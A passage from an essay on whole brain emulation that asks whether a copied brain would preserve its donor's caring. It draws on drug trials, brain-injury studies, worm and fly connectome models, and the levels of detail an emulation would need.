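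People can gamble or overeat without caring any less about others. A man who loses the family's savings at roulette may love his children as much as he ever did. But caring affects what he does only if it is strong enough to compete with his other desires, and the tablets seem to have strengthened some of those. An emulation with its dopamine set slightly too high might be as fond of the sister as its donor was and still let the telephone ring because it was in the middle of a bet.

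The effect also depends on the patient. In the Spanish study, those who developed these problems were more likely to have had similar problems before or to have an impulsive personality. So the same error in a dopamine setting might ruin one emulation and barely affect another, and engineers could not assume that an error harmless in one donor's emulation would be harmless in the next.

### The price of a stranger's pain

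In trials on healthy volunteers, researchers assign the drug at random, so the people who get it shouldn't differ systematically from those who don't. The most relevant trial, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), measured how much money people would give up to spare someone pain. In it, 89 people took either a placebo or 30 mg of citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs serotonin's action. Another 86 took either a placebo or 150 mg of levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken which.

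The researchers first gave each volunteer electric shocks on the wrist to find a level that was mildly painful but tolerable. The volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The volunteer always received the money, but the shocks went to either the volunteer or an anonymous stranger. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

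Crockett and colleagues fitted a model to the choices. Leaving out its adjustment for people's dislike of losses, the value of switching from one option to the other is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ measures aversion to harm. Someone with κ = 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit. A person is indifferent when ΔV = 0, so the price of one shock is

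Δm/Δs = κ/(1 − κ)

Each volunteer has one κ for their own shocks and another for the stranger's. When money is measured in pounds, a κ of 0.31 corresponds to about 45p a shock, and a κ of 0.42 to about 72p.

People on the placebo gave up 44p for each shock they spared the stranger and 35p for each shock they spared themselves. Citalopram raised these amounts to 73p and 60p. Over the whole session, people on citalopram chose 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves than people on the placebo did. The drug did not change how painful the shocks felt. Its effect was larger in people who received more of it for their body weight, as one would expect if the drug was responsible.

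Citalopram therefore made people more reluctant, within a single session, to cause pain to anyone, including themselves. That reluctance matters a great deal to caring, but the drug did not make people care more about strangers in particular. An emulation with its serotonin set too low might be equally careless with other people and with itself. Citalopram acts on serotonin throughout the brain, so the trial cannot show whether particular serotonin cells have separate effects on concern for others, as they do in the care of mouse pups.

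Levodopa had a weaker effect. People who took it no longer put a significantly higher price on the stranger's pain than on their own, and they chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than people on the placebo did. The result was barely significant (p = 0.04). The two drugs' effects on the gap between self and stranger did not differ significantly (p = 0.15), so these results don't justify linking serotonin specifically to harm and dopamine to selfishness.

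These people were still decent on levodopa. They gave a stranger's pain about the same weight as their own, anonymously and at their own expense, which is as much as many moral philosophers have asked for.

### Oxytocin and the trust game

For years the most famous human evidence that a chemical can change social feeling came from research on oxytocin. In an experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues, one player chose how much money to give another, the experimenter tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. First players who had taken oxytocin as a nasal spray gave more, and many people concluded that the hormone produces trust.

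The result has not held up. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a 2015 review counted six failed attempts to replicate it. The senior researcher on the original experiment then joined a large replication whose methods and analysis were registered in advance. In 2020 that team reported that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

A second well-known experiment also failed to replicate. Volunteers wrote down private information, put it in an envelope, and chose whether to seal it before giving it to the experimenter. Those given oxytocin left the envelope open far more often. The original experiment was single-blind, as *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals* points out, and the effect disappeared under double-blind conditions. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, by Lane, Mikolajczak and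 colleagues (2015), reports two failed attempts to replicate the effect. The samples were big enough to rule out a large effect but not a small one.

In a third experiment, 30 people chose the word that best described the expression in photographs of eyes. They got about 27 of 36 right after oxytocin and about 26 after a placebo spray. Even if that difference is real, it concerns how well people read emotions, and someone can read an emotion without being moved by it.

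These failures remove a popular argument for premise 1, but that premise has better support elsewhere. They also weakly support premise 2. If an extra dose of oxytocin makes no reliable difference to how people treat one another, a modest error in an emulation's oxytocin level may not make much difference either. That inference holds only if enough of the spray reaches the brain, and it covers only a slight excess of the hormone in dealings with strangers. The vole experiments are still the best guide to the effect of too little oxytocin on a mind attached to one particular sister.

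### A copy that knows and does not care

The patients with ventromedial damage from a burst blood vessel lost most of their concern for other people but kept most of their knowledge of what is good for them. Caring must therefore depend on a mechanism that knowledge does not supply, which is premise 1. The citalopram trial also supports this premise, since the volunteers presumably knew as much about strangers and pain after the tablet as before it.

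But a copy could have any of the faults that damage this mechanism in a person. Suppose an emulation has every neuron of its donor and a perfect map of the connections, but the engineers have set the signals from the ventromedial cortex to the brainstem at a tenth of their proper strength. By most measures the copy would be almost perfect. It would recognise the sister's voice, remember the summer they shared a room, and be able to explain why a good sister ought to call back. It might still not call, much like a patient whose injury had cut those connections.

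The earlier calculation assumed that a botched copy might pass a test of caring half the time. Koenigs and colleagues' six patients suggest that this is too low for a test made up of ordinary moral questions, since they gave the normal answer to every question about a clear wrong. If botched copies pass 90 times in 100, a pass raises the probability that the emulation cares from 0.66 to only 0.67.

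### How much caring survives

Most of the evidence that human concern is fragile comes from people whom researchers chose because something dramatic had happened to them, so it may make concern seem more fragile than it is.

Suppose 10,000 people recover from a brain injury, but 100 of them lose their concern for their families while keeping their memory and speech. A neurologist studying moral feeling will recruit from the 100. She will find that all her patients remember their children but are indifferent to them, and her readers may conclude that brain injury commonly has this effect, although 99% of the injured still love their children. Her work shows what else survives when concern is lost. Someone building an emulation needs to know how often concern is lost when something small goes wrong, and a study of only those 100 cannot measure that.

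In studies that include less striking cases, caring usually survives. The 12 comparison patients in the prefrontal study had brain damage and normal emotions, but the researchers had chosen them because their injuries lay outside the areas thought to matter for emotion. About half of people with frontotemporal dementia do not develop sociopathic behaviour, according to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, even though the disease attacks those areas. Of the Parkinson's patients on dopamine agonists, 83% had none of the four disorders.

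Common illnesses can have partial effects on caring. In *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012) compared 20 people dependent on alcohol with 20 who were not, and found that the dependent group more often approved of harming one person to save several. The prefrontal patients' judgments differed in the same direction. Millions of people are dependent on alcohol, and many of them are devoted to their families. Answering a trolley problem differently doesn't show that they have stopped caring.

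Everyday life offers more evidence of the same kind, though nobody has collected it systematically. People go on loving their children through colds, fevers, months of poor sleep, general anaesthetics and years of antidepressants, so the mechanism behind that love can't need every chemical to be at exactly the right level.

However, an emulation might tolerate changes less well than a living brain. Doctors prescribe drugs at doses that most patients tolerate, so records of ordinary treatment cover a fairly narrow range of chemical change, and the engineers' errors could easily fall outside it. Citalopram also alters one system in a brain that is otherwise intact and can adjust, whereas a new emulation might have hundreds of slightly wrong settings at once, and any process that would have corrected them might be wrong too.

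On the other hand, engineers could repair an emulation much more easily than a surgeon can repair a damaged cortex. If weak signals to the brainstem had made the copy indifferent, engineers could strengthen them, but only if someone had noticed the indifference. The prefrontal patients' families noticed the change in them, while IQ tests detected very little. So it would be sensible to let the sister spend a few months with the emulation, including some bad weeks when she needs something from it, and then ask her whether it is still the person she knew.

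## Simulated worms and flies: what a wiring map reproduces

Nobody can run that check until a person has been emulated. The closest systems are computer models of two small animals, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly. Biologists have mapped the wiring of both, so the models can serve as a first test of premise 2, the claim that a good enough copy includes the mechanisms behind an animal's motives.

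### The worm

*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, whose wiring biologists published in 1986. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes an international collaboration that simulates the worm's neurons and soft body to learn how its behaviour arises. If the wiring were enough for a faithful emulation, one should have followed long ago, but four decades later, models of the worm still reproduce only particular behaviours.

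One reason is that the map shows which neurons connect but not which connections matter. A light touch on the tail makes a worm speed up. The neurons that detect the touch form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but only one of those classes is essential to the response. That class receives just two chemical synapses and two direct electrical junctions from the touch-detecting neurons, so counting connections could not have identified it.

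The wiring can even leave open whether a worm approaches something or avoids it. One type of sensory neuron detects a pheromone released by other worms. Its chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while its electrical junctions help draw the worm towards it. A receptor for neuropeptides, which are small protein-like signals, can silence the electrical route, so the worm's response depends partly on chemistry.

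Neuropeptides, dopamine and serotonin are neuromodulators, chemicals that change how groups of neurons respond. They can drift to cells that the releasing neuron does not touch, so electron microscopy does not show where they act. Mandelbaum's argument about uploads started from this limitation.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the gap between living worms and a model built from the wiring. In 113 worms, they used light to activate one neuron at a time while they recorded the others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. They then ran the same experiment in the model, in which gene activity was used to estimate whether each connection excites or inhibits.

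Pairs of neurons with a strong predicted response did tend to respond more strongly, so the wiring was informative. But the model predicted the sizes of the responses less accurately than guessing the average each time. Randi and colleagues then fitted the strength and sign of every known connection to their measurements, without allowing new connections. This improved the fit, but it was still poor.

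Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better than in ordinary worms. The neuron RID has few outgoing connections, all weak, and the model predicted that activating it would not affect three types of neuron. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants.

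The worms belonged to a sluggish strain and the researchers had immobilised them, which may explain part of the mismatch. The model's assumptions about timing may also contribute. A worm is so small that a peptide can diffuse through much of its head, but diffusion may work less well in a human brain.

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many of these invisible links there might be. It counts a link wherever one neuron makes a peptide, another makes a receptor that responds to it, and the two have fibres in the same bundle. About 34% of all possible links were present, against 2.5% for synapses. For 302 neurons, that is roughly 31,000 peptide links and 2,300 synaptic ones. Only 5% of the pairs with a peptide link also had a chemical synapse between them, so one map is a poor guide to the other.

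The 34% figure covers routes that a signal could take, many of which may carry nothing most of the time. Even so, it suggests that the worm's chemistry is not simple. The worm has about 150 genes for peptide receptors, similar to the number in humans.

Modellers deal with this gap by optimising the model, as Lei Ma's team did with BAAIWorm, one of the most detailed worm models. The team published it in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. BAAIWorm combines a model of the brain with a lifelike body in a simulated fluid world, and it reproduces the zigzag path by which a worm approaches an attractive chemical. In a description that appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025), the team explains that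 the model brain contains 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, those involved in sensing and movement. After the team had put in the cells' shapes, electrical properties and connections, the model was "only structurally accurate" and needed a further round of optimisation to make its activity realistic.

It was sensible for the team to adjust the network after copying it, but the adjustment makes the finished worm's zigzag weaker evidence of what the wiring does by itself. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues that a whole-worm model would require several kinds of experiment on the same animal, and data from many animals.

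### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The best-known fly model involves far less adjustment. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons, nearly all of a fly's central brain, using a connectome reconstructed from electron microscope images.

Each model neuron has a voltage v that rests at −52 millivolts (mV). Input from other neurons changes a second quantity, g, which pulls the voltage up or down, and both fade when the input stops:

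dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here V_rest is the resting voltage, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to rest and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Whenever an upstream neuron fires, g changes after a short delay by

w = s × n × 0.275 mV

where n is the number of synapses from that neuron, and s is +1 if it excites and −1 if it inhibits. The synapse counts come from the connectome. The signs come from software that predicts, from the images, which transmitter each neuron releases. By these equations a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most neurons need several inputs close together.

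Every neuron obeys the same equations with the same constants, whatever its shape or type. Shiu and colleagues took all the constants from earlier work except the 0.275, which they chose so that strongly activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would produce about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9. This motor neuron lifts the largest part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They therefore fitted the model to feeding, but they tuned only one number for the whole brain, which allows much less mimicry than tuning an emulation freely would.

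MN9's response to the sugar neurons depends mostly on the wiring. With the real connection strengths, activating them made MN9 fire in every run. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths at random, it fired in only 1 run out of 100.

They then tested the model's predictions by switching neurons on or off with light in live flies. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons that respond to weak salt encouraged feeding, but in the model these neurons reduced MN9's firing, though they didn't stop it when the sugar was strong. Live flies behaved the same way. The model also predicted that the pathways for sugar and water share many neurons, and silencing the sugar neurons made live flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water.

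Grooming was an independent test, since nobody had tuned the model to it. A fly cleans its antennae when neurons at their base detect a disturbance. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to the same cell in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, though the counts alone might suggest that both would. Recordings from live flies confirmed the prediction.

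Experiments agreed with 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check. Of these predictions, 106 were about whether activating a given type of cell would make a fly extend its proboscis. The model got 101 of them right, but answering "no" every time would have got 92 right, because only 14 of the cell types had that effect. On the other 58 predictions, most of which were harder to get right by default, the model's accuracy was 84%.

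One type of cell, Usnea, makes a large difference to feeding in live flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out, and disabling a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides had the same effect on feeding as silencing the cell. The model includes neurons that release dopamine or serotonin but treats them as ordinary excitatory cells, so a spike from one slightly raises the voltage of the neurons it connects to for some tens of milliseconds and does not change how they respond to other inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still largely omit neuromodulation.

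### The virtual fly that Eon built

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu now works, gave this brain model a simulated body. In the company's video, the fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and eats.

At launch, Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the result "a real uploaded animal" and looked forward to human uploads that would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". This is about the strongest form of the argument from origin. Nemitz (2026), in *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, relays a similar claim that the fly is a real copy of a biological brain rather than an agent trained by reward (reinforcement learning).

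Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. Readers can use it to compile a fairly complete list of what did and did not come from a measured brain.

| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections and synapse counts | The scan of a fly's brain |
| Sign of each connection | Software predictions from the same scan |
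| Behaviour of single neurons | One simple set of equations for all of them |
| Vision | A separate model that combines wiring with training on a visual task; it barely affects what the fly does |
| Body | An X-ray scan of a fly, with 87 joints and simulated physics |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Signals from the world to the brain | Engineers' choice of which sensory neurons to activate, and how strongly |
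| Signals from the brain to the body | A few output neurons, with hand-set effects on speed, turning, grooming and feeding |
| Hunger, hormones and learning | Largely missing |

A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's engineers used a handful of them to control the simulated body, much as you could predict a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. They updated brain and body in turn every 15 milliseconds, which they say may be too slow for some behaviours.

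Andregg's post says the fly has "91% behavior accuracy". That figure matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 paper, which modeled a brain without a body. Eon's technical account gives no score for the embodied fly. Launch text quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* puts the 2024 model's accuracy at 95%, which is about what it scored on the 106 cell types alone.

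A viewer should infer very little from the lifelike walking, as Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body. Signals from 148 sensors in the body went to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and an artificial neural network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The simulation walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's wiring, because all the learning took place in the artificial network.

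Eon's fly is better than this, because its engineers connected the right sensory neurons and used output neurons that experiments have linked to the right actions. The fly's decision to stop and groom runs through a copied circuit that the 2024 tests support, but its leg movements when it walks rely on a trained controller. A video cannot show which parts of the behaviour come from the circuit and which from the controller. Repeating the shuffling test on the embodied fly would help, since any behaviour that continued after the brain's wiring was shuffled could not be evidence that the engineers had copied the brain correctly.

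Eon Systems warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can recover a fly's full range of behaviour. It says a broader range will probably require more learning, more detailed connections to the body and more recordings of activity. A new map may help with the connections to the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes research from June 2026 that traces how a fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body, which earlier brain maps left out.

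### Does the model fly want sugar?

The virtual fly walks to food and eats it, which we would attribute to hunger in a live fly. But a hungry animal's response to food also depends on how long it has gone without eating, and weakens after a meal.

Live flies fit this description. Starved flies extend the proboscis to sugar much more readily than fed ones, as *Acetic acid activates distinct taste pathways in Drosophila* confirms. To find out where hunger acts, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2022) used light to activate individual types of neuron in fed and starved flies (*Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*). Starved flies should respond more than fed ones if hunger acts at or after the activated neuron, but no differently if it acts earlier, because the light bypasses the earlier steps.

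Starved flies extended the proboscis more often than fed flies when the light activated the sugar-sensing neurons or either of two types of cell in the next layer. When it activated MN9, the final motor neuron, fed and starved flies did so equally often. So hunger makes the early part of the circuit more responsive without changing the motor neuron. A thirst-like state, produced by making the flies' body fluid more concentrated, also changed the circuit. Clavicle, one of the two hunger-sensitive cell types, responded only to sugar when flies were hungry but to both sugar and water when they were in the thirst-like state.

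Dopamine is partly responsible for making hungry flies respond more to sugar. The review *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila* describes a single dopamine neuron that becomes more active the longer a fly starves. Silencing it makes starved flies less responsive to sugar, and making it more excitable makes even fed flies more responsive. *Molecular characterization of gustatory second-order neurons reveals integrative mechanisms* reports that gene activity in the second layer of taste neurons also changes between the fed and starved states.

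None of this happens in the 2024 model. Shiu and colleagues list internal state and long-range neuropeptides among its omissions, and each run lasted one simulated second, too short for hunger to develop. Eon's fly runs longer, but its makers say that internal state, hormonal change and learning are largely missing, and Andregg says that it cannot form long-term memories. As described, it has no mechanism that would make it keener on the banana after going without food or less keen after eating.

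Engineers can represent hunger in a simulated fly by making its sugar neurons fire faster, and the rest of the circuit might then respond realistically. But the engineers would have set the level of hunger, and it would stay the same until someone changed it.

On the learning theory of desire, the model fly does not want sugar, because it learns nothing from sugar. On the action theory, the fly's disposition to approach and eat might count as a desire in a very weak sense, though Quinn's man, who is disposed to turn on radios, gives us reason to doubt that a disposition is enough. The feeling theory gives no clear answer for a live fly, let alone a simulated one. On balance, the model seems to reproduce feeding behaviour without the drive that normally governs it.

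A more complete copy of a fly might be hungry. If modellers measured how the dopamine neuron changes the sugar neurons, and what makes the dopamine neuron more active as the fly starves, they could copy those processes too. The resulting hunger would have the right origin. But the present model shows that a copy can pass most tests of feeding before anyone has put hunger into it. All but a few of those tests check what happens when particular neurons fire, and a copy can get that right even if it never lacks anything.

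Missing a person is a little like hunger, since it grows with absence and eases on contact. Suppose engineers copied the woman in the earlier examples the way Shiu and colleagues built their fly. The copy might answer her sister's calls with the right words every time, but it would answer the same way whether the sister had last called an hour ago or months ago. If the sister stopped calling, nothing would build up in the copy to make it call her.

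### Many settings, one rhythm

If engineers added the missing chemistry, they would have to set many more values, most of which they could not measure in the donor. Research on crabs and lobsters suggests that this may matter less than feared, but also that it will be harder to check.

Crabs and lobsters have a cluster of roughly 30 neurons that drives the stomach. Some of them produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire in a repeating sequence. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit, varying the cells' properties and the strengths of their synapses. Versions with very different settings produced almost the same rhythm.

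This is encouraging for premise 2. If many different settings can give a crab a normal rhythm, engineers may only need to find a combination that works, rather than recover the exact values in one particular brain. Living brains presumably also rely on having many workable combinations, because their cells constantly replace their proteins and could hardly keep every value fixed.

A combination is not the same as a set of individually reasonable values, however. Take a toy circuit in which a fly's response to sugar is

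R = p × q

where p is the sensitivity of the sugar neurons and q is the strength of their connection to the next cell. A fly with p = 1 and q = 6 has a response of 6, and so does a fly with p = 6 and q = 1. Suppose that a modeller measures both flies and builds a third from the averages, p = 3.5 and q = 3.5. Its response is 12.25, about twice as strong as that of either fly he measured. Engineers who filled the gaps in a human scan with average values from other people could make the same mistake.

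A matching response does not reveal which settings produced it. Someone who saw only the two original flies' responses would think the flies identical, but hunger would make them respond differently. If hunger adds 1 to the sensitivity of the sugar neurons in each fly, the first fly's response rises from 6 to 12, while the second fly's rises only from 6 to 7.

Real circuits that behave alike can also respond differently to stress. When Marder's laboratory warmed the stomach circuits of living crabs, the rhythm sped up but kept its normal order over a wide range of temperatures. Beyond that range, the rhythm broke down in ways that varied from crab to crab, though their rhythms had looked much the same in the cold.

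A donor's affection might survive in a copy whose settings differ somewhat from hers, just as the rhythm survives different settings. But if the engineers had tested the donor and the copy only on comfortable days, they would not know how the copy would treat the donor's sister when it was frightened, exhausted or grieving. To find out, they would need records of the donor in those states and would have to put the copy through something similar.

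## How exact the copy must be

An emulation must match its donor closely enough to care about the donor's sister on bad days as well as good ones. It doesn't have to match every value exactly, since crabs with quite different neural settings can produce the same rhythm. How close the match must be depends on which biological details affect caring and how long the caring has to last.

### Eleven levels of detail

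People usually describe an emulation's exactness by the size of the smallest things it tracks. John Fiala proposed a scale of this kind at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it for their roadmap. From level 4 onwards, each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What the model tracks | Storage for a human brain (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and the steps of thought, as in early AI programs | Unknown |
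| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them | 0.00003 |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Each neuron's spikes and the changing state of its synapses | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages, currents and the state of modulation | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 1 million |
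| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10 million |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | 100 million |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those complexes are | 1 billion |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule | 310 trillion |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Unknown |

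Shiu and colleagues' fly brain model is at about level 4. Much of the evidence about drives concerns finer levels. Citalopram changes how much serotonin surrounds a cell, which a model would track directly only at level 6 or finer. Hunger changes which genes are active in a fly's taste neurons, and tracking that would require level 7. But a model can include the effect of a process without tracking the process itself. Engineers could give a level 5 model a rule that makes its sugar neurons more sensitive the longer it goes without food, without modeling the genes.

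They would have good reason to take such shortcuts. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human brain in real time would take about 10^18 calculations a second at level 4 and about 10^22 at level 5, ten thousand times as many.

An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The poll is weak evidence, because the roadmap names only 13 participants, including Robin Hanson and several philosophers. Fiala thought that an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain. It would probably take level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels and chemical signals inside the cell contribute. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the question as unresolved.

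### Whether detail stops mattering at some scale

Physicists can predict how a laser's light will grow or fade without following each atom inside it. If two sets of processes differ enough in size, speed or energy, a model of the larger or slower ones can leave out the details of the smaller or faster ones. Sandberg and Bostrom call this gap scale separation. Turbulent water has no such gap, so predicting the large swirls means simulating the small ones too.

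The roadmap assumes that the brain is more like the laser. The most likely places it lists for a cut-off include the synapse, where a simple rule for the strength of a connection might replace the chemistry, and the boundary between single molecules and concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without a cut-off.

Experimenters have influenced an animal's decisions about what it senses by stimulating a single neuron, so a model that tracks only the average activity of large groups of neurons would sometimes get decisions wrong. These experiments don't show whether a model of single neurons must also include their molecules.

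Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a "gold standard" model in as much detail as modellers can manage, then simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changes. To learn how much detail caring requires, modellers could do this with a prairie vole and note when the simulated vole stopped preferring its partner to a stranger. It might lose that preference before it stopped finding its food.

Every model will contain some error, even at the right level. The roadmap's standard, that the error should be smaller than the brain's own noise, works well for a single telephone call. It can fail over months, because a consistent error builds up while random noise partly cancels out.

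Suppose that the donor's attachment to her sister rises or falls at random each day by a typical amount σ, and that the copy also loses a small fixed amount b each day. After n days:

typical random change = σ√n

accumulated loss = b·n

If the drive loses an average of b per day and also changes randomly with a daily standard deviation of σ, the total loss exceeds the typical total random change after (σ/b)² days. If b is a tenth of σ, nobody would notice the loss on any one day, but after 100 days it is larger than the typical random change.

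Something, such as the sister's next visit, probably pulls a real attachment back to its usual strength. If 5% of any deviation disappears each day, the loss in this example levels off at 2σ, while the typical random deviation is about 3.2σ. The copy's attachment then stays within the range that the donor's own might have reached. So engineers should worry less about a small error in the strength of an attachment than about an error in whatever restores it.

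### What would count as success

Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, later objected that its report was not really a roadmap. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Koene said the report concentrated on scanning the brain's structure and did not explicitly address system identification, which is working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. His example of system identification was Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, which models how incoming patterns of spikes become outgoing ones.

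The objection is a little harsh, since the roadmap lists deducing function from scans as both a milestone and a major uncertainty. But Koene is right that before engineers can say they have identified a component, they have to decide which of its signals matter, and so what kind of emulation would satisfy them. They can scan a brain without deciding this. He also suspects that emulations will model most of the brain at one level and some places in more detail. The hypothalamus, which has many rare cell types, would be an obvious place for more detail.

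Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists success criteria for brain emulation. The list begins with a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two, none of which is yet an emulation. A functional brain emulation would produce basic brain activity, such as that of deep sleep. A species-generic emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn. An individual emulation would also keep most of one person's memories and skills, and its activity would resemble that of the person's brain more closely than any other brain's activity does. The roadmap mostly sets aside the further criteria of filling a social role, having experiences, and being the same person.

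None of these criteria covers what the emulation cares about. A species-generic emulation might comfort a crying child but love nobody in particular. An individual emulation might have lost all concern for the donor's sister and still resemble the donor more than it resembles anyone else, just as a man with prefrontal damage is still more like his old self than like his neighbour.

It is better to state how exact the copy must be for each claim about it. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly rate models separately on wiring, cell types, neuromodulation and several other properties, and rate a model's learning by whether it lasts for seconds, days or years. For caring, the most useful claims to separate are that the emulation reacts with concern now, that it keeps this donor's attachments, and that it will still care after months.

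### Reacting with concern now

Suppose the emulation sees a child trip and hears her cry. It turns towards her, feels or at least registers some alarm, and reaches out. The episode takes less than a minute, so it depends mainly on firing dynamics, meaning how neurons respond to one another from moment to moment. To reproduce this, engineers would need the wiring, a good model of each type of cell, and the right balance between the circuits for care and those for attack or indifference. They would not need to model learning, and could hold the slower hormones at fixed levels.

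Not every chemical could be held fixed. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which the dopamine from a single release falls by half in about a tenth of a second, so its level can change several times before the emulation reaches the child.

djbinder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that firing dynamics are probably tractable. Neuroscientists have known the basic equations for decades, and people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The second point is less reassuring about concern. Patients with ventromedial damage also think and speak well, and their concern for others is what they have lost.

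This claim is still the easiest of the three to satisfy, because it does not depend on anything specific to the donor. Engineers could fill many gaps with data from other people, as long as they checked that the borrowed values worked together.

### Keeping this donor's attachments

The engineers cannot use other people's data to find out whom the donor loves. They must get that information from her brain, and there is good evidence that it would still be there after her brain had stopped working. In some operations, surgeons cool the patient until electrical activity in the brain stops for a time. *Structural brain preservation* points out that long-term memory and personality survive this without major harm, so they must depend on the brain's structure rather than on continuous firing. A woman's love for her sister presumably survives too, since the families of these patients would have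 noticed if it hadn't.

It is less clear which structures matter. Neurons receive many of their synapses on tiny bumps called dendritic spines. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) mentions that on some mature neurons, these spines disappear in the cold and grow back in the same places when the tissue warms up, so something else must record where they were. An engineer who scanned the tissue while the spines were missing might conclude that the connections were lost, although the neurons still had the information to rebuild them.

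The scan would also have to record receptors, since the same chemical can excite one cell and inhibit another depending on their receptors. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but cannot distinguish its receptors. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that an ordinary microscope can see fine detail, does better because technicians can label chosen molecules with fluorescent antibodies. According to djbinder, it can show four to six kinds of molecule in one pass and up to 20 with repeated staining.

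Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008, and thought it "probably crucial" to model all their interactions. Technicians with 20 labels would have to choose which receptors to label. If they wanted to preserve the donor's attachments, they might start with the receptors for oxytocin, vasopressin, dopamine and serotonin, and estimate the rest from the type of cell. A team that only wanted the emulation to do the donor's job might choose different labels and never find out what it had missed.

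### Still caring after months

A person's attachments change even when they last. The donor learns that her sister has moved house, forgives her for a quarrel, and gets used to seeing her less often. An emulation that runs for months needs learning rules that let its attachments change in these ways too.

The brain changes at very different speeds. Neurons respond to a signal within milliseconds. Their synapses strengthen or weaken for up to a few seconds, change more lastingly over minutes to hours, and form or disappear over days to weeks. The slower changes depend on more molecular machinery, and scientists understand them less well. Imaging a synapse in full detail destroys the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapse at that resolution for a week.

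Most brain models avoid the problem by freezing the connections. In djbinder's view, a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories. A frozen copy of the donor might be distressed to hear that her sister was in hospital, but would not remember the news the next day.

One advantage of freezing, however, is that faulty learning cannot wear away the copy's concern. Engineers could run a frozen emulation for a short task, restart it from the original scan, and get the same attachments each time. This might suit someone who wanted an hour's careful advice from a copy of the donor. It would be useless for looking after the sister through a long illness, and if the emulation can feel, repeatedly erasing what it has experienced might wrong it.

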